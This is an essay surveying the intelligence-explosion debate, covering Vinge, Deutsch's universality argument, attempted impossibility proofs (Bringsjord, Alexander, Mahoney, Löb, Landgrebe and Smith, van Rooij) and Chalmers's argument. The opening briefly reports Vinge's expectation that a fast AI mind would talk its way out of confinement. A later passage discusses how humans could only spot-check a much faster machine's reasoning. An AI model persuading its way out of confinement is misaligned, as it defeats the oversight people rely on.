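Vinge made a similar distinction in 1993. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". He expected such a mind to talk its way out of confinement and guessed it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks would feel like about 57,000 years. "Strong superhumanity" meant more than extra clock speed. He found it hard to describe, but thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of smaller minds, some of them very competent. This category therefore overlaps with both the collective and the quality forms.

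To explain the difference, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no. If that is right, speed can't make up for every difference between minds, and a mind might exist that surpasses ours in the way ours surpasses a dog's. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh, a computer scientist who expects machines to surpass people but doubts that there will be a runaway, uses the same example to argue that faster chips won't bring greater intelligence by themselves. He says a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess.

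The thought experiment supports Walsh's conclusion better than it supports the existence of strong superhumanity. It shows at most that there is one large step below us, and there could still be none above. It also depends on the assumption that a mind that fails for a long time is unable to succeed, which human history gives us reason to doubt. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, points out that our ancestors made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years, with brains that he considers perfectly adequate for science. Someone who watched them for a thousand of those years would have learned very little about what their brains could do.

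Vinge added that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and then ran it fast, "we might see something different". If so, the dog is limited by how its mind is organized rather than by what it is made of. People face a similar limit unless the human mind is already organized well enough to think anything that can be thought.

### The universality argument

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, believes that it is. His argument from hardware runs as follows:

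1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. The human brain is a universal computer, which means that it could run any program another computer can run if it had enough time and memory.
3. A machine can therefore have no advantage over a brain, as hardware, except in speed and memory.
4. Technology can give people the same speed and memory.
5. So human brains can think anything that a machine can think.

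A related version starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a definite procedure. Each step of a Turing machine is simple enough to carry out with pencil and paper, so if a superintelligence's thinking is also a computation, a sufficiently patient person could reproduce all of it. Because the thesis is about procedures that people can follow, this version must also assume that whatever goes on inside any physical mind is computable. Hutter (2012) makes that assumption explicitly in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, and most people in this debate accept it.

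Deutsch's second argument is about explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), quoted in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, he claims that people can understand whatever can be understood. If the difficulty is speed or memory, computers will help, as pencil and paper always have. To claim that people can't understand something for any other reason, he writes, is to claim that the world is not explicable, which he considers equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He therefore thinks that a true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person, and that engineers will build one in a single jump, because universality doesn't come in degrees.

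Deutsch's remarks about apes reveal a weakness in the argument from hardware. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons. If so, an ape's brain is good enough hardware for human thought, yet apes don't do physics. Chalmers similarly notes that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within one computational class. People might therefore be in the same class as a superintelligence and still be as far below it as mice are below Einstein. To rule this out, Deutsch needs his claim about explanation, because only that claim separates people from apes.

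### A trillion steps

Two minds that can compute the same function may differ so much in speed that one could not replace the other in practice. A person who carried out one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years for a trillion steps. A processor that performs a billion steps a second needs less than 17 minutes.

Deutsch accepts that speed matters. He told Patel that some versions of the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people can acquire whatever hardware the machines have. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily. Even if it were possible, a greater-than-human mind has to surpass unaided humans, not enhanced ones, and people without the enhancement would be as far behind as before. *The Fallacy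 of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses Deutsch of confusing universality in theory with performance in practice.

That criticism is fair if Deutsch means that all minds are equally intelligent. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that no mind is above ours in kind, because a difference in the resources minds need is a difference in degree. But the distinction may not matter much if one mind can do in minutes what would take another longer than recorded history.

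Someone can also carry out the steps without understanding them. Suppose a machine produces a proof ten million lines long, and each line follows from earlier ones by a rule that a schoolchild could check. At one line a second, a person could check it all in about 116 days and would then have excellent reason to believe the theorem. But they might still be unable to say which ideas made the proof work or whether a similar theorem was true, and they might not notice if the central idea were replaced with a worse one. Mathematicians usually mean at least this much by understanding a proof. A commenter in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* makes the same point about childhood. He could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic in kindergarten, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked the rules out again if he forgot them.

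Another participant objects that Deutsch never equated explaining with computing. This is true, so the example of the proof doesn't refute him, but it also means that the theory of computation doesn't support his claim about explanation. He still argues that if people can't understand something, either they lack speed or memory or the world makes no sense. There seems to be a third possibility. An explanation might require a mind to consider fifty interacting ideas at once, which people can't do. They could write the ideas down, but they would still consider only a few at a time. A mind built differently might find the same explanation easy, with nothing supernatural involved. Deutsch could call this a shortage of memory and propose to fix it with hardware, but the changes needed might amount to building a new mind.

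Patel also tests the claim against differences between people. If everyone is a universal explainer, differences in intellectual performance should come from what people have learned and what they want. Patel cites studies of identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replies that the twins may share some unidentified trait that leads adults to treat them alike. That could be so, but the same reply would work against almost any finding of this kind. Deutsch could concede the point about IQ and still say that slow learners would eventually reach the same understanding, but the claim would then have no bearing on what any human or machine achieves in a lifetime.

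### Truths closed to human minds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees, whom Deutsch was answering, had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The philosopher Colin McGinn stated this idea carefully in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). In his terms, a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know experience only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he thought no inference from either would produce the concept that connects them.

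McGinn insisted that the property is a natural one and that a different kind of mind might understand it, so his view is an example of the third possibility that Deutsch leaves out. It is weaker as evidence of closure, because people haven't yet explained consciousness, but for most of history they hadn't explained heredity either. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't understand the questions it is unable to answer, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it.

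The physicist David Wolpert's version avoids Dennett's objection. In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* (2022), he stresses how limited human language is and asks whether the mathematics people express in it is limited too. The worrying cases would then be questions that nobody can pose. Nobody could give an example of such a question without posing it, so this view is hard to check. Deutsch's opposite view is no easier to check, since people can't survey everything that can be explained and confirm that they understand it all. Chalmers leaves the matter open, suggesting that if consciousness turns out to be too hard for humans, our superintelligent descendants may make some progress on it.

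Some people conclude from this that "super" describes a mind's resources and not its intelligence. The advantages usually listed for machines, they argue, are speed, memory, tirelessness and the ability to copy knowledge instantly. They compare such a machine to a crane, which lifts more than a person but is still only lifting. They add that a result nobody could ever explain to a motivated human learner would not deserve to be called intelligent.

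They are right about much of the usual list. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimates that digital components could be ten million times faster than neurons and could communicate about two million times faster, and these are both resources. But Bostrom also lists specialized modules and the freedom to edit a mind's software, which could change how a mind thinks as well as how much it thinks. Requiring that a result be explicable to humans also settles the question by definition. By the same standard, a chimpanzee could conclude that quantum theory isn't intelligent because it can't be explained to chimpanzees. If enough resources let a machine do what no human or group of humans could do, the achievement would be just as great as if it had come from something other than resources.

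### Where speed turns into intelligence

Hutter considers what happens when a mind, its surroundings, or both speed up. If a virtual world and everyone in it speed up by the same factor, the inhabitants notice nothing except that the world outside seems to slow down. If only the surroundings speed up, a mind receives more information for each decision but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, and its decisions should improve until it has extracted everything useful from its information. Anyone dealing with a faster mind in real time will therefore often find it a better one, even though its methods haven't changed.

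He then asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. Most people would probably say no. But many AI programs give better answers when they have more time, so extra speed improves their answers under a deadline. The clearest case is chess, where a program that followed every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly without any insight. Only a lack of computing power prevents this. Enough speed could therefore make a very simple mind better at chess than any grandmaster, although the dog example was meant to show that speed can't improve a mind in this way.

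Looking further ahead in chess takes enormously more computation. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra move of look-ahead, counting White's and Black's separately, multiplies the work by about 35. A program that examines every legal move would see fewer than four moves further if it ran a million times faster. Better methods of choosing which lines to ignore can gain as much without new hardware. Deutsch credits such methods with every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948, but that claim is too strong, because faster computers surely helped too.

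Hutter concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and Chalmers agrees. Chalmers proposes separating gains in speed from gains in the underlying methods, and then letting people stipulate which of them count as gains in "intelligence". On that proposal, the dispute over whether a fast mind is more intelligent is partly about how to define "intelligent".

### Upper bounds and the human level

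Some tasks have a best possible performance. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a player who never loses, so in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an intelligence explosion would be impossible at any speed. Hutter asks whether the real world has a similar limit. The measure of intelligence that he and Legg devised has a maximum, which is reached by an ideal agent called AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, but machines could keep getting closer to it.

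We can't tell from a maximum score alone how much room for improvement remains in practice. If a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily towards a limit of 1, it would appear to grow without limit if we measured it as 1/(1 − *I*) instead. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible for chess, but notes that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. He doubts that people are already close to the maximum, but can't rule it out. If they were, machines could differ from us only in speed and information, and people could follow the machines by watching recordings in slow motion.

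Walsh is just as uncommitted about where the limits are. The speed of light and the unpredictability of radioactive decay constrain any thinking machine, and some problems stay intractable even for computers that improve exponentially. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near such a limit, but little reason to think the limit is far above us. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes more firmly that the difficulty of predicting the world sets no meaningful upper bound on what AI could do.

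Walsh also asks why the human level should be special. Bostrom had written that machines would pass it quickly and soon be far ahead of people. Walsh replies that human intelligence is one region on a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people, and that it isn't clear whether the level that matters would be average human intelligence or that of the smartest person ever. Copernicus and Darwin each showed that people were less special than they had believed, and Walsh expects AI to show the same about human intelligence.

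His question is at least as awkward for Deutsch, who treats the human level as special in a different way, as the point beyond which no mind is better in kind. Deutsch can answer that the first universal computers were feeble, yet could in principle run any program a modern one can, so a threshold can be low and still have no further threshold above it. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can support a civilization were close to the greatest possible, or if evolution had nearly exhausted the space of possible minds. These points about likelihood don't refute Deutsch, but they suggest there is a good deal of room above the human level in degree, and perhaps in kind.

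### The Manhattan Project in one second

In his most useful example, Chalmers supposes, as a skeptic might, that human methods of thinking are already close to the best possible, so no mind could be much better in kind. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks this being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, if not mice.

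Five years contain about 158 million seconds. If all the project's thinking ran ten million times faster, in line with Bostrom's figure for digital components, it would take about 16 seconds, so the example isn't far beyond what he considers physically possible. But the project also needed enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and a test explosion in the desert. A being that finished the theory in one second would then have to wait for the factories. In Hutter's terms, it would have a lot of time to think about very little new information. The example is most convincing for work that consists mainly of thought, such as mathematics, software and planning.

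Designing AI systems is partly work of this kind, although it also requires experiments. Bostrom distinguishes what a form of superintelligence can do directly from its indirect reach, which includes what it can do by creating something else. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. This isn't true of every fast mind, since even a fast dog can't design anything. But people can, so a sufficiently fast or well-organized population of human-like minds might create a mind better in kind, if such a thing is possible. Good's inference therefore doesn't have to begin with a difference in kind.

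A difference in kind would matter more than a difference in speed to anyone checking a machine's work. If the machine only thought like a fast human, a person could learn any one of its ideas. But a person would need more than 2,700 years to follow one day's thought from a mind running a million times faster, so people could check only samples. If the machine used concepts that people can't acquire, they might not understand even the samples, and would have to judge the machine by its results.

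## Attempted proofs that a machine cannot build a smarter one

Some authors have tried to refute Good's inference with theorems from logic and computer science. A sound proof of this kind would show that an intelligence explosion is impossible, however well machines perform today. Each author picks a precise property of machines, applies a mathematical result about it, and draws a conclusion about intelligence. Most of the mathematics is correct, but the conclusion about intelligence is usually the weak step, because the chosen property may have little to do with skill in science or engineering.

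### Machines beyond the Turing level

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, published his argument in 2012 as a commentary on Chalmers's article. It depends on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that could. In 2000 Joel Hamkins and Andrew Lewis worked out what a Turing machine could do if it finished infinitely many steps and then carried on. It could run any program through all its steps and then check whether the program had stopped. Such a machine is called "super-Turing", and nobody has built one.

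Bringsjord's main argument, as Chalmers summarizes it, is that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing system, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI will stay at the Turing level and never reach superintelligence. His secondary argument is that people are super-Turing while AI is limited to the Turing level, so AI will never even match people.

The theorem behind the main argument holds in a narrow form. If one Turing machine writes a program and another runs it, the pair is equivalent to a single Turing machine, so it can't solve the halting problem either. But this bears on superintelligence only if a more intelligent machine has to belong to a higher computational class. Chalmers's most important reply is that intelligence varies enormously within one class, as it does between mice and Einstein. A program that picks legal chess moves at random is likewise in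 the same class as one that beats every grandmaster. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the Turing-level class.

Walsh points out that no growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy (2017) agrees in *The Singularity May Be Near*, but replies that a machine doesn't have to solve those problems to count as superintelligent, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

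Chalmers also questions the theorem's sense of "create", which covers only what a machine can do with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI might send ordinary instructions to a robot arm to build a super-Turing machine that uses those processes. A computer can already run a factory that makes Geiger counters, even though no program can calculate when the counters will click.

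Chalmers's remaining replies concern the claim that people are super-Turing. Bringsjord has defended it elsewhere with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true arithmetical sentences unproved. People can supposedly see that these sentences are true, so they must be more than formal systems. The usual objection is that people can see only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and they may not know whether a complicated system is consistent. Chalmers thinks the Gödelian arguments fail. He adds that if people were super-Turing, some natural process in the brain would presumably be responsible, and engineers might use the same process in a machine. Bringsjord rules this out with the strange assumption that super-Turing people have only Turing-level resources for creating AI.

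### Alexander's Knight-Darwin law

The mathematician Samuel Alexander proved a theorem directly about one machine making another. He gives the formal proof in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) and uses the theorem to cast doubt on the intelligence explosion. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), he explains the theorem less formally and compares it with a principle from biology.

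His measure of intelligence uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. ω + 1 and ω + 2 come next, and ω · 2 comes after infinitely many more. The sequence continues through ω² and has no largest ordinal.

Alexander represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A short loop that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal larger than the ordinals of all the programs it prints. A program counts as a notation for an ordinal only if everything it prints does too, and the definition excludes circular cases, such as a program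 that prints itself.

An agent's score is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. Going from ω to ω + 1 to ω + 2 is routine, but reaching ω · 2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that covers all of these steps. Alexander therefore thinks that reaching higher scores requires pattern-matching, creativity and generalization. No machine can list every notation, so none can reach every level of the scale. He doesn't claim that this is the one true measure of intelligence, and he suggests that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for it.

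Suppose that a machine X creates a machine Y. Alexander proves that X has a higher score than Y if the following conditions hold:

1. Both machines are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true.
2. X knows Y's complete code.
3. X knows that Y is truthful.

He also idealizes knowledge. A machine knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows, and it knows every logical consequence of what it knows.

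In the proof, Y is told to list notations for ordinals forever. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that would print the same list. X doesn't have to run P, which might take far too long. Because X knows that Y is truthful, it knows that everything on the list is a notation for an ordinal, and therefore that P is one too. P stands for the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal on Y's list, and that ordinal is Y's score. X's score must be larger than any ordinal for which X knows a notation, so it is larger than Y's.

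A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. Any step down from ω lands on a finite number, such as a million, and after that at most a million steps remain. So there can't be an endless line of truthful machines in which each machine creates the next one alone, knowing the new machine's code and that it is truthful. Alexander compares this with the Knight-Darwin law, the principle that no organism fertilizes itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another individual.

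The result against endless lines of machines does little to rule out an intelligence explosion, since a line can still have any finite number of generations, and a thousand might be plenty. The result about a single parent and child is a more serious objection. In 2019 Alexander wrote that it suggests no machine could design even one more intelligent machine under these assumptions. He concluded cautiously that an explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", though his results don't rule it out.

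He found one loophole himself. Two machines could each write half of Y's code and keep it secret from the other. If they trusted each other, both could trust Y, but neither would know its complete code, so the theorem wouldn't apply. But if a single machine had made both of them and could infer everything about Y from them, Y would still rank below that first machine.

Y might also learn from the world after X builds it. Alexander answers that at any moment Y has made only finitely many observations, so somebody could tell X about all of them before comparing the two. But the theorem then compares Y with a better-informed X, so it doesn't show that Y couldn't overtake the X that built it.

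One objection is that a machine can print a copy of itself. Alexander grants this, but replies that the machine can't then know that the copy is truthful, because it would have to know the same about itself. The logician William Reinhardt had shown that an idealized machine can't know both its own code and its own truthfulness. So a machine can easily make a child that equals it on Alexander's measure, provided it doesn't know that the child is truthful.

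X can also make a child that ranks higher than X. Suppose X prints a copy of itself and adds a description of X's code and the statement that X is truthful. The addition is true, so the child is also truthful, though X can't know this. The child knows X's code and that X is truthful, so by Alexander's own theorem it ranks above X. The child can make a still higher-ranking child in the same way, and so on. In 1939, Turing studied sequences of logical systems built on this principle.

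Alexander's theorem is therefore correct, but it limits what a maker can know about its child, not how high the child can rank. The measure is also far from ordinary intelligence. Adding a statement like the one in the example would hardly make a machine a better engineer, and Alexander accepts that Y could be faster than X and appear better at solving practical problems while ranking below X. People and today's AI systems all believe some falsehoods, so none of them meets the first condition.

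### What a sealed program can add to itself

Another argument relies on K, the shortest-program measure of complexity from Legg and Hutter's formula. In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a data compression specialist, used it to argue that programs that rewrite themselves could gain very little.

Suppose a program *p* receives no input, and let *x* be what it has produced after *t* steps. Anyone who wants to reproduce *x* needs only *p*, the number *t* and an instruction to run *p* for *t* steps. It follows that

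$$K(x) \le K(p) + K(t) + c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *t*. Writing down *t* takes roughly log₂ *t* bits. After a billion billion steps this is about 60 bits, or fewer than eight bytes. If *p* had a complexity of a million bits, any successor it had produced by then would have a complexity of at most about 1,000,060 bits, plus the constant.

This result is also sound, but it limits intelligence only if more intelligent machines must be more complex, and complexity is a poor measure of skill. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, yet it can't perform any task. A program that would play perfect chess by exhaustive search, however, could fit on a few pages.

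AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a more practical example. It started with the rules of the game, a learning procedure and a neural network whose moves were almost random. After training only against itself, it played at a superhuman level and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. A short seed can generate all the random numbers used in such training, so the trained network can be at most slightly more complex than the program that produced it, even though it played far better than the untrained network.

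Computation turns what is implicit in a program into something usable. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure for this, logical depth, which is roughly the time the shortest program takes to produce a result. A machine that improved itself over a long run could gain a lot of depth while its complexity barely changed.

The bound also applies only to a sealed program, and a machine that reads, takes measurements or runs experiments is not sealed. A camera that sends a million bits a second could supply far more new information in one second than a sealed program could add in a billion billion steps, although much of that information would be useless. The argument does show that a machine cannot work out facts about the world by thought alone if its program and data don't already imply them. It would have to measure the mass of an undiscovered particle, for example.

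### Trusting a successor

The Löbian obstacle gets its name from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system that can handle arithmetic, and let □φ mean that *T* can prove the sentence φ. The theorem is:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

If *T* can prove the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* can already prove φ. Suppose *T* could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove this statement for the false sentence 0 = 1, and could therefore prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

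In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the problem this creates for a machine that rewrites itself. They considered a machine that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal. Suppose it wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out every action of the successor in advance, so it has to prove in general that the successor will do only what the successor has proved to be good, and that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving the second claim if the successor uses the same formal system.

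The machine could still approve a successor with a weaker system. For example, it might start with a basic system and ten extra assumptions, each of which is that the system below it can be trusted. It could then approve a child with nine assumptions and a grandchild with eight, but none would be left after ten generations. This resembles Alexander's descending ordinals and has a similar cause, since both require the maker to be certain that its child is right.

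Building something doesn't normally require that certainty. Programmers have written chess programs that play far better than they do without proving that the programs choose good moves. Mathematicians rely on standard set theory even though, if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A machine could likewise build a successor, test it on problems whose answers are easy to check, and keep it if it did well. Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and he studied the obstacle because he wanted self-improving machines to keep their goals. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims can come to trust its own later judgments in a way that a reasoner relying only on proofs can't.

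Igor Aleksander, another of Chalmers's commentators, similarly argued that designing a system with greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replies that engineers might copy a brain by brute force and develop the theory afterwards, when they could easily experiment on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also produce intelligence by a route quite different from the human one. Yampolskiy thinks the worry is partly justified, because people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. But they have still built machines that outperform them at particular tasks.

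The obstacle could still matter, because a machine that cares a great deal about its goals might refuse to build a successor it couldn't vouch for. That refusal would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, but a less cautious machine might go ahead.

### Whether engineers could get as far as human intelligence

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and University at Buffalo philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can engineer even human-level AI, so there will be no first machine to start a series of increasingly intelligent ones. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) reports that they also argue that a machine could not have a will, because every AI application depends on human intentions.

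Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their main argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behavior of a complex system well enough for engineers to use.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind in software, which requires such a model.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

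Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as non-ergodic, meaning that averages over space and time lose information about them, and non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation has both properties, since the average of many conversations is a poor guide to how any one of them will go, and a reply may depend on something said an hour earlier.

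Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university, accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is a complex system. He objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no *known* kind of mathematics can model it. To prove that modeling it is impossible, they would have to show that no other kind could exist, and they don't. As a small example, he cites their claim that there are three types of Turing-computable logic and names three more, one of which researchers at their own university had studied for about forty years. He also points out that a book they cite as an authority on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic".

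Rapaport's objection to the third step is stronger. He distinguishes emulating a mind, which means reproducing its internal procedure, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Most AI researchers want only the results. These don't have to match any particular person's, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within their range. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that people are imperfect drivers, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do.

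ChatGPT also provides some evidence against the argument. Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for human-level AI, and they claim that no adequate training data for it could exist. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the university announced their book. Its developers trained it on samples of text, without equations that predict how a conversation will go. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluent conversation is not mastery, but a machine can evidently take part in a complex process without the kind of model they require.

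Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning from examples is the part that can't work. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they offer a mathematical proof. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a rebuttal, sets out the problem they analyze, which they call AI-by-Learning. A learner receives examples of situations and the behavior that people show in them. It has to find an algorithm *A*, with a description no longer than some limit, that satisfies

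$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation drawn from the distribution 𝒟, *B* is the set of possible behaviors, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that count as human-like in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as the situations get larger, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if 2 behaviors out of 100 are human-like, guessing succeeds 2 percent of the time, and the algorithm has to do noticeably better than that. The learner only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such an algorithm.

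Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that this modest task is intractable: the resources it needs grow so fast with the size of the problem that no practical method can solve large cases. They call the result the Ingenia theorem. The proof uses Perfect-vs-Chance, the problem of deciding whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or none does much better than guessing. Computer scientists have strong reasons to think that this problem is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that an efficient method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.

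According to the rebuttal, the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The data in a Perfect-vs-Chance problem can be like the output of a good cipher, which is easy to produce with the key but practically impossible to predict without it. Human behavior may be far more regular. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behavior includes patterns as hard to predict as a cipher's output. They would also have to account for every learning system being better at finding some patterns than others, since a neural network could fail on every cipher and still learn to speak.

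The gap is easier to see in children, who learn much of their behavior from the people around them. If no practical method could do this, children couldn't do it either. If they manage because they are born with helpful biases, engineers could try to give machines similar ones. Language models also predict the next word of ordinary text correctly far more often than chance. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become larger without limit. A machine that matched people wouldn't contradict it either, because people deal only with situations of limited size. The more general result still holds that no efficient method can learn every pattern a short program could produce.

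### Evolution as a test

Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human beings. Anyone who claims that a process can't produce something more intelligent than itself has to explain how this happened, and each of these arguments has to be consistent with it.

If people are Turing-level, Bringsjord's theorem is no obstacle to evolution, because there was no higher computational class to reach. If they are super-Turing, then evolution, a mindless process, built super-Turing systems out of ordinary matter, and it is harder to see why a machine with access to the same matter could not. The limit on sealed programs doesn't apply to evolution either, since natural selection added information from the environment to genomes for billions of years. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because evolution doesn't prove anything.

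Alexander's theorem doesn't apply to evolution, because evolution has no knowledge of its offspring. A machine could avoid the theorem in the same way by varying its own design and keeping whatever performed best. Choosing at random wouldn't be enough. Alexander shows that if a machine picks its successor at random from several candidates and knows that the result will be truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, so all of them rank below it. The machine escapes the theorem only if it judges its candidates by their performance and accepts that some of their beliefs may be false.

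Landgrebe and Smith can answer that their claim is only about what engineers can do, and evolution isn't engineering. That's fair, but engineers can also set up a process of trial and selection without being able to model the result. Van Rooij and colleagues have a better answer. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, so its success doesn't show that anyone could repeat it with a practical amount of computing.

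Chalmers had argued that because evolution produced intelligence, artificial evolution should be able to do so within centuries. Carl Shulman and Bostrom reply that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, and that anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be on one of them, so our own existence is weak evidence that evolving intelligence is easy. Octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are somewhat better evidence, though Shulman and Bostrom don't consider the matter settled. Chalmers accepts enough of this objection that he relies mainly on brain emulation instead.

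These doubts are about how difficult the task is, so they don't support a proof that it is impossible. A single success, even an extraordinarily lucky one, refutes the claim that intelligence can come only from something at least as intelligent. Engineers trying to repeat it also have an advantage over evolution, because they can choose what to select for and can study brains that already work.

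## Chalmers's argument from human-level to far superior machines

Even if no theorem prevents a machine from building a more intelligent one, people who expect an intelligence explosion still have to give reasons. Chalmers tried to do this in 2010 by turning Good's two sentences into a numbered argument. He wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which premise is false, though he didn't claim to have a proof.

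### Three premises and their qualifications

Chalmers writes "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for greater-than-human AI and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he sets at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
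4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers calls premise 1 the equivalence premise, premise 2 the extension premise and premise 3 the amplification premise. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon after"s. He thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

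The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers pointed out that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might bring people to AI+, but it's far less than the distance from a mouse to a human. Hanson's objection would be much stronger if Chalmers's argument had no time limits.

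A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters are unfavorable circumstances, such as a shortage of resources or a nuclear war that destroys the world's chip factories. Motivational defeaters include a lack of interest in building the next machine and active attempts to prevent it. If each machine used its full capacity and still improved on its maker by less than the previous machine had, that would be evidence against the amplification premise rather than a defeater.

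In a scathing account of one of Chalmers's talks, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that with the defeaters included, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)". Chalmers explicitly rejects the definition that would make this criticism fair, under which anything that prevents superintelligence is a defeater, because it would make his conclusion nearly trivial. The boundary is still blurry, since he admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Someone who expects progress to stop for lack of electricity could therefore accept his whole argument and still predict that superintelligence will never arrive.

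Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. Governments might ban the research, or the machines might see that creating successors isn't in their interests. Cadets and staff with whom he discussed a ban at the West Point military academy generally agreed that the US government wouldn't try one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines first. One reply is that a single AI+ with a strong desire to create greater AI+ would make an explosion inevitable. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that machine is the first AI+, but otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

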